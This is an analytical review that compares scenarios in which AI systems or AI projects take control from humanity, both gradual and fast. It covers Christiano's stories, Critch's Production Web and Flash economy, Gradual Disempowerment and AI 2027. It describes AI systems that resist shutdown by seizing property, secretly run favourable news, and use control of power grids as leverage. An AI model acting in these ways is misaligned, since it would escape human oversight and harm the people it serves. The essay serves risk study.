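He also thinks people could stay safe from this kind of failure only through a large, deliberate effort to rely less on fragile machines. He thinks this might be very expensive, but he doesn't estimate the cost.

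### How strong the pressure has to be

Clarke and Martin compared how much competitive pressure each story assumes, meaning the push to keep deploying AI despite known risks. They ranked the Production Web highest because its companies continue for years despite obvious danger and make little effort to correct their systems. The scenario in the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay requires less pressure because its problems are subtle and visible disasters are rare, so people can keep deploying AI without ignoring much evidence.

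The pressure in the story of the boom is harder to judge. Clarke and Martin first argued that the story needs somewhat stronger pressure than the first part of the essay, because it contains more visible accidents and people need a reason to continue after each one. In a later comparison they concluded that it assumes weaker pressure, because society makes a serious effort to repair its systems. The two judgments are compatible if the pressure to keep using AI is separate from the pressure to neglect repairs. In the boom, people feel strongly that they can't stop, but they still have the time and money for repairs that people in the Production Web lack.

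Clarke and Martin think the second part of the 2019 essay requires strong pressure to keep deploying AI systems, because its early failures are alarming. A police system that seizes property to avoid being switched off is harder to ignore than a factory that cheats its auditors. If such disasters kept getting worse, only very strong incentives could explain why people continued to deploy the systems. But Christiano also writes that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. In that case, far less pressure is needed, because people see few reasons to stop.

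The danger therefore depends partly on how easily AI systems can be fixed. Clarke and Martin think it is greatest when fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. Each success gives people confidence to deploy more systems and hand over more decisions. If fixes always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, early accidents pile up and people probably become cautious.

Successful safety work can also increase the incentive to remove humans, even without more competition. When a fix removes the errors that human reviewers used to catch, a firm may reasonably conclude from the evidence it has that review is no longer worth its cost, and drop the reviewers. If a later, more capable system fails in a new way, the firm no longer has the people who might have noticed.

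### Institutions that no longer need people

The four older stories all involve AI systems with the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system does what its user asks. As in the older stories, competition between firms and between states drives much of the change, but they add several incentives that those stories hardly mention.

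Regulation and taxes fall mainly on human work. An employer has to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for a person, while few similar costs apply to an AI system, so a firm may replace someone who does the job as well as the AI system would. People may also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. If students expect software to do most accounting in ten years, fewer will train as accountants now, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. A profession can shrink in this way, and some dependence on AI could develop, before AI can do the work.

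Governments also have incentives to hand decisions to software. It can administer rules around the clock at low cost. Provided that rulers can control it, it also doesn't build a rival power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, which would make it attractive to rulers who want fewer people able to say no to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people largely because they depended on them. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and grant political rights. Companies needed customers with money, and most people get that money from work. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI takes over the work, people could still vote and boycott companies, but institutions would lose an important reason to serve them.

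Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Governments in such states can give the public less attention and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how far established institutions would erode. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are also a problem for the argument, since they do no paid work and in many democracies receive generous pensions because they vote. But pensioners live in states that still need most other adults, and their rights depend on human officials, judges and police officers. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly any of its people.

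Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would correct another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would move the problem from the economy to politics, because people would have money again but would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives no growth figure. In its milder scenario, the economy grows substantially and people become richer, but their share of economic power shrinks. In its harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford basic necessities even though total output is rising. GDP could soar in both, so people couldn't tell from a large growth speed-up which scenario their society was in.

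Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in institutions no longer needing people, whereas the 2021 claim is about whether people could manage without AI. Both problems are likely to arise as AI replaces human work, but they have different remedies. A reserve of trained engineers would help a country survive an AI failure, but it would give ordinary citizens little influence over a government funded by taxes on machines.

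### What the gradual accounts leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the people in these scenarios are strangely passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that always makes matters worse, but people who see a threat usually push back. He points to English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than the textile workers were.

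People also react to events before they happen. A rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of very advanced AI could set off protests, laws or conflicts strong enough to change its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". It could stop development altogether, or a government could crush the protests and make the existing course harder to change.

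He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese state has tighter control over its companies, so some places may hand over far more decisions than others. This is a good objection to the idea that the whole world will lose control together. A country that kept its people practised at making decisions could also help others recover after a failure. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that the countries that hand over the most will become the richest and most powerful.

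Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes would strengthen dependence on AI. He expects workers and business owners whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it politically. Children and adults may also become attached to AI companions and resent attempts to take them away. Other people would rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom, and he doesn't estimate which side would be stronger.

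*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers the objection that these scenarios assume people will be passive. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they propose measures including taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. They also say resistance might fail later because governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest.

Resistance is most likely to succeed while people's work is still valuable, which may be before most of them feel much harm. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power when they went on strike because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write equally good ones, a strike would barely hurt the studios.

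The critique gives reason to think that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but not that they are much less likely to lose it eventually. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and he doesn't rule out an AI takeover. The pauses in AI training in 2026 are an example of the pushback he has in mind.

### Nuclear weapons or fossil fuels

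Whether people would keep deploying AI that they know to be dangerous depends partly on which earlier technology it resembles. Clarke and Martin compare it to nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. Governments have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945, so if AI is like them, the slow scenarios look far-fetched. The same scenarios look normal if AI is like fossil fuels, because the world went on burning coal and oil long after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s.

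The history of near misses could be evidence of restraint. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, notes that people can look back only on histories they survived. Suppose the Cold War could be expected to produce about 20 dangerous incidents. If half of them led to a war that killed everyone, any survivors would remember about 10 on average. If only one in 20 did, survivors would remember about 19. Sandberg therefore finds the large number of recorded near misses oddly reassuring, and Clarke and Martin take it as a sign that something pushes strongly against the worst outcome. The inference is shaky because nobody knows how many incidents to expect.

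The nuclear comparison also has a weakness that matters more for the slow scenarios. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons, but they built tens of thousands of them. A state can get much of the benefit of a missile without firing it, because the missile deters enemies while it sits in its silo. An AI system has to be used to earn money or defend a country, so restraint would mean giving up most of its value every day, which is a much greater sacrifice than not starting a nuclear war.

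Clarke and Martin identify conditions under which AI would resemble nuclear weapons. A smaller disaster of the same kind would have to set a clear precedent, the harm would have to follow quickly after the mistake, and people would have to know in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. The second part of Christiano's 2019 essay could meet the first condition if it includes violent early failures. His other two stories meet almost none of the conditions, because their harms are slow and look like ordinary fraud, lobbying or bad management.

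Fossil fuels fit those two stories much better. Burning them brought immediate benefits, but the damage came decades later and fell mostly on other people. The world also depended on coal and oil by the time evidence of the damage was available, so stopping at once would have caused immediate hardship. People could accept that the danger was real and still have good reasons to keep burning them for another year.

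Faster economic growth gives firms less reason to worry about distant harm, but if AI speeds up everything, the harm may also arrive sooner. Suppose a firm expects to pay $100 for damage ten years from now, and returns on investment match the growth rate. At 3% growth, the firm would need to set aside $74 today to cover the cost. At 30% growth, it would need only $7, because the money would grow faster. If the damage came after one year instead of ten, the firm would need to set aside $77 even at 30% growth, about as much as in the 3% case.

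The fossil-fuel comparison is probably the better guide to the years in which dependence develops, when AI is profitable and its harms are disputed. A sudden, lethal and unmistakable AI disaster could shift behavior towards the nuclear pattern. But by then a society might rely on AI as heavily as it relied on oil, and lack the people and equipment to do without it even if it knew it ought to stop.

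## Scenarios in which AI or one AI project takes control quickly

In a fast takeover, an AI system, or the project that controls one, goes from a weak starting position to control of the world, leaving people weeks or months to react instead of years. Some explanations of how this could happen depend heavily on economic incentives and fast growth, and others hardly at all.

### One system that nobody can stop

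In the best-known fast scenario, often called "brain in a box", a single AI system becomes far more capable than people at every task, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Its goals differ from what people want, and once it is free to act, nobody can stop it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the scenario, which fits Yudkowsky's view of sudden self-improvement.

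In these scenarios, incentives matter mainly before the takeover. A company or government builds the AI system for profit or military power, and may skimp on safety because it is racing rivals. Unless the system escapes or persuades its testers to let it out, someone also has to release it, and that could as easily be a criminal or an extremist as a business. After the release, incentives to keep the system running matter very little, because it takes control before people can organize a shutdown.

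Economic growth matters even less. An economy that grows by 3% a year grows by about 0.25% in a month, so if the takeover lasted a month, growth would look ordinary until the end. The final speed-up factor could still be enormous, but the growth would come after people had lost control, too late to make them dependent on AI. The takeover wouldn't require dependence anyway, because such a system would also defeat a country with trained engineers and manual controls in every power station, though it might take slightly longer.

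The 2021 claim therefore has little bearing on this scenario, except that the incentive to remove humans could matter inside the company that builds the system, even if shops and hospitals have automated very little. A developer that lets AI design its successors without waiting for human review saves time but may lose the last chance to notice that something is wrong.

### A takeover with free houses

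In Critch's "Flash economy", many systems spread at once. The story is a fast version of his Production Web and appears in the same essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, a company gives away software for automated bargaining to get people to use its new digital currency. Developers use it to build "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and take a cut.

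| Time | What the DAOs do |
| --- | --- |
| Day 60 | Dozens of them arrange deals |
| Day 90 | Many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably |
| Day 150 | They have agreements with almost every major company |
| Months 6 to 12 | One of them builds free solar-powered homes, reaching 100,000 a day |
| Year 2 | They arrange nuclear disarmament, then start to cover the Earth with factories |

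The DAOs' early benefits deter people from interfering. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. The DAOs also secretly run news sites that publish favorable stories about them. Some officials worry, but governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good. Almost everyone gains within a year, so a politician who wanted to stop the DAOs would have to oppose popular benefits such as free housing. In the slow scenarios, by contrast, a firm often automates because it fears losing to its rivals.

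In the second year of Critch's story, a factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more each day until it runs out of resources. If each factory lasted one day, their number would double about every ten hours, some 20,000 times faster than today's economy. At that rate, factories covering one hectare each would fill all the land on Earth in about 15 days. The expansion in the story takes months, so shortages of materials or energy must slow it down. Critch doesn't give a growth rate for the whole world economy.

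By the time people agree that the DAOs threaten them, the factories are well defended and "intertwined with our basic needs". People have become dependent in less than two years, too soon to have forgotten how to do their old jobs, but the story suggests another way this could happen. DAOs run robotic farms and aim to feed a large part of humanity for free. Few farmers could compete with free food, so many would presumably stop planting. If the free food then ended, they would still know how to farm but would have nothing to harvest until the next season. This weakens the earlier objection that very fast growth leaves no time for dependence, because a society can stop producing what it needs much faster than it forgets how to produce it.

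Christiano doubts that competition alone would lead to such outcomes if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. He argues that the AI could keep up with its rivals and still serve people, because serving them takes only a small share of its resources. Critch replies that ignoring people could bring a considerable advantage early on. He argues that company boards would stop checking on their AI systems if the meetings made their companies slower than others.

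Their disagreement depends largely on whether meeting human wishes takes resources or time. Suppose serving people reduces a company's growth rate by 1%. By the time a ruthless rival that started at the same size has doubled ten times, the company is still 93% as large as the rival. If waiting for human decisions halves its growth rate, it is only 3% as large. Christiano's argument works well for the resources used to feed and house people, but less well for the time spent asking them what to do next.

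### A war that a human reviewer doesn't prevent

The same essay describes a "Flash war", a disaster that doesn't involve an AI takeover. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, each system retaliates automatically if it detects an attack. In the other, people watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. A false alarm leads to the same war in both versions.

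Human review makes no difference here because the reviewers can't check the report and have orders to act on it. Reviewers with more freedom to use their own judgment might help, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. But countries that want their threats to be believed have a reason to take this freedom away, so military competition can undermine human review without removing the reviewers.

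### Keeping a lead while everyone speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2019 that one project could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden leap in AI. He considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. If "faster" refers to how quickly output doubles, this is a speed-up factor of roughly 10 to 100.

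He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the industrial era, when the best war fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also expected the leading project to stay ahead, because the best-known project attracts talent and investment and can lobby for rules that hold its rivals back.

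Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. For example, a project with 300 ideas that its closest rival lacks is three years ahead if the rival finds 100 ideas a year. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months.

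| Pace of progress | Lead needed to conquer the world | Lead that 300 ideas provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the industrial era | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 years | 0.03 years (11 days) |

The project always has a tenth of the lead it needs, so a speed-up that everyone shares doesn't bring it any closer to conquering the world.

The leader could do better by finding many secret ideas as research speeds up. If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in years would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that start accelerating three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In practice, projects also learn from public research. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources, its rivals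 benefit from most of the same progress, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

Fast growth also makes secrecy expensive. Suppose a company pays its expenses from an $80 billion fund and sells nothing, while other companies double their wealth every year. After three years, the fund can buy at most the share of the world's computers that $10 billion could buy at the start. This gives the company a strong incentive to sell its technology, but selling it helps others learn from it. The company might limit what others learn by selling access to an AI system while keeping its design secret, much as search engines sell advertising without publishing their algorithms.

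Kokotajlo still thinks that one project could take control. He guesses that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. The company might gain control of a government without a war, through lobbying and political campaigns that use its technology. Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but finds this much less plausible for a company.

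Uneven growth could also help the leader. One reader of the review suggested that AI research might speed up much more than spying and leaks, which depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. If research ran ten times faster and copying stolen designs still took four years, the leader would gain 40 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo accepts that this would help the leader but is unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

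### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The MTAIR team include a purely economic route to a decisive advantage. They assume that a project has in effect taken over once it produces more than half of world output, even if it has never attacked or manipulated anyone. If it starts with a share s of world output and doubles n times while the rest of the world stands still, its share becomes

s × 2ⁿ / (s × 2ⁿ + 1 − s).

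A project that starts with 0.1% of world output has 34% after its output doubles nine times and just over 50% after ten. If its output doubles every three months, passing 50% takes two and a half years, or longer if the rest of the world also grows.

| Doubling time of the rest of the world | Time until the project passes half of world output |
| --- | --- |
| No growth | 2.5 years |
| 23 years (today's rate) | 2.5 years |
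| 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 4 months | 10 years |
| 3 months | Never |

In the last row, the world economy grows about 92 times as fast as today, but the project still produces 0.1% of world output. Whether the project takes over depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else, which can't be worked out from the speed-up factor alone. The MTAIR team link faster growth to a higher chance that one project wins, because they expect growth to widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. This is reasonable if the leader starts to grow earlier or has a technology that others can't copy, but not if everyone speeds up together.

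A head start also has to be long compared with the doubling time. Suppose the rest of the world stands still for nine months and then grows as fast as the project. With three-month doublings, the project grows eightfold in that time, from 0.1% to 0.8% of world output, and its share then stays constant. To pass half of world output within nine months, it would have to double about every 27 days, a speed-up factor of about 300. With a three-month head start, the factor would have to be about 900. Some of Hanson's forecasts would allow a factor of 300. Growth of 20–30% a year, as Growiec and Prettner expect, would be far too slow, because ten doublings would take 26 to 38 years.

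The assumption that one project can grow this fast while no one else grows is also doubtful. The project has to buy land, metals and electricity from other people, who become richer and can invest in AI themselves. It could outgrow them more easily if it could make almost everything it needed, like the automated companies in the Production Web.

Half of world output is probably more than a project needs to take control, and the MTAIR team treat it as an upper bound. They point out that Hitler first took over Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, without owning close to half of its economy. A large share of output could also give a project less power than it seems to. If the project's factories were undefended and stood in countries with strong armies, a government could seize them.

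### A race told month by month

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. They drew on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might develop. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

In the scenario, OpenBrain mainly uses AI to speed up its own research. Its first research agent speeds up progress on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, and its second triples the pace in January 2027. By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a third agent, which match 50,000 of the world's best programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Even so, progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is not the only limit on research.

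People at OpenBrain lose control of this research because they work too slowly. They need several days to check what the third agent does in one day. If one person needed three days to check one copy's daily work, checking all 200,000 copies would require 600,000 people. OpenBrain had about 3,000 employees a year earlier. It therefore uses an older AI system to monitor the new one, although the older system is less able to interpret the work. The company does this mainly to preserve speed rather than to save wages, since insisting on full human review would lose nearly all the speed it had gained.

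The race makes the company even less willing to slow down. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's second agent. The American president responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage. The theft shows how quickly a lead can disappear, and the race continues because each side now has a close rival to fear. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, both countries then cut corners on safety and push for full automation despite public objections.

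In the AI 2027 scenario, AI transforms research before it transforms the economy. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year and the stock market has risen by 30%, but AI has only begun to take jobs. *Introducing AI 2027* puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy in about 2029. An AI developer and the armed forces could therefore come to depend on AI while most shops and hospitals could still manage without it. National figures for growth or automation would give little warning of this dependence.

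*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Tom Davidson's forecast, which follows a similar timetable. AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become clearly superhuman within another year. Businesses might take much longer to let AI do the jobs it could do, so even under this forecast, superhuman AI could arrive while people still largely run the economy.

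Economists can read the same scenarios much less dramatically, with fairly modest economic growth in the few years before AI takes control. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and compares it with *AI 2027* and Davidson's model. If AI added that 32% over four years, growth would rise by about 7 percentage points a year, a speed-up factor of a little over three. That is well above mainstream estimates, such as 1.5 points a year of extra productivity growth, but far below Hanson's forecasts.

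### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that the progress they describe for 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything, might happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In a note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025, they pushed back their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. In another note that November, they stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later.

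The forecast also relies on a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. This length had been doubling every four months since 2024, and in the scenario this trend speeds up further. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which is still very fast but shows no further acceleration.

In the scenario, every researcher at the fictional company OpenBrain manages a team of AI agents by January 2027. Most of OpenAI's researchers already did so at peak times in October 2026, but this doesn't show that their research had become three times faster, as OpenBrain's does. OpenBrain also keeps training and releasing new systems throughout 2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that year. The real companies have raced a little less relentlessly than those in the scenario, at least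 after AI systems had visibly caused harm.

### What people have already handed over

The more control and resources people have handed to AI, the less capable it has to be to take the rest. The calculation of economic size shows roughly how much this matters. If an AI system or project doubles in size every three months, one that starts with 0.1% of world output needs ten doublings to pass half, which takes two and a half years. One that starts with 10% needs just over three doublings, or nine and a half months, and one that starts with 40% needs less than one, or under two months. A nine-month head start would therefore almost be enough for a project that already ran a tenth of the economy, though it would be of little use to a tiny one.

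The skills an AI system needs to take control also depend on what it already controls. A system that starts with nothing has to gain the use of other people's property, so it probably needs to be superb at hacking or persuasion, while one that already controls factories, drones and power stations may only need to use them well.

A system that shows its hostility early gives people time to fight back, so it must be more capable to take control than one that seems harmless until it acts. A fairly limited system could also take control if society has a weakness it can exploit. Clarke and Martin describe an AI only slightly ahead of its rivals that has "a single good trick", such as exceptional skill at manipulating people. It could take control without much help from earlier automation, although nobody knows whether such a trick exists.

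The trade-off makes dependence more important than the MTAIR diagram suggests. In the diagram, dependence matters only if nobody gains a decisive advantage, but it could also help someone gain one. Suppose one company's AI runs the power grids of 50 countries that can't operate them by hand. The company, or its AI, could threaten to switch the grids off, and might not need an army to get its way. Stronger incentives to remove people from decisions could therefore make a sudden takeover easier, as well as a gradual one.

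Handing control to AI doesn't always make a takeover easier, however. If countries spread their power grids, banks and armies among many competing AI systems, a single project would have to defeat opponents that also use advanced AI. This is why the winner in Kokotajlo's soft takeoff needs to be very capable. A takeover requires the least capability if people hand a great deal of control to one system, or to several that would act together.

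### The scenarios compared

In the table, "A" marks what appears in a scenario's original text, and "I" marks an inference from that text. "Brain in a box" has no single original text, so only the capability that defines it has an "A". The first five rows are the slow scenarios.

| Scenario | Incentive to hand over control | Growth | Dependence on AI | Capability needed to take control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
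| Goals that are easy to measure | Strong: countries that slow down fall behind (A) | People get richer for a while; no rate given (A) | Yes, even for fixing problems that AI causes (A) | Very low, since people hand over control (I) |
| A boom that nobody understands | Strong, especially between the US and China (A) | Change speeds up every month; no rate given (A) | Yes, including for defense (A) | Moderate: systems already run factories and drones (I) |
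| Production Web | Very strong: automated firms prefer each other (A) | Plenty of cheap goods; no rate given (A) | Yes, for basic needs (A) | Moderate (I) |
| Systems that wait until recovery is impossible | Strong enough to outweigh early disasters (I) | No rate given; fast progress makes it worse (A) | Yes, it triggers the takeover (A) | Fairly low, because systems strike during a crisis (I) |
| Gradual disempowerment | Strong: competition, taxes and rulers' interests (A) | Substantial; no rate given (A) | Yes, while institutions stop needing people (I) | Enough to replace human work; no seizure necessary (A) |
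| Brain in a box | Needed only to build and release the system (I) | None needed beforehand (I) | Not needed (I) | Extremely high, starting from almost nothing (A) |
| Flash economy | Strong: early benefits win people over (A) | Each factory builds five more a day; no rate for world output (A) | Yes, within about two years (A) | High (I) |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Strong for the leading project, which gains talent and investment (A) | 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution (A) | Not needed, but it would help the winner (I) | Very high, because rivals also have advanced AI (I) |
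| *AI 2027* | Strong: a race with China and other companies (A) | Most of the economy automated by about 2029 (A) | Probably among developers and armed forces first (I) | High, but lower if governments and armies already rely on AI (I) |
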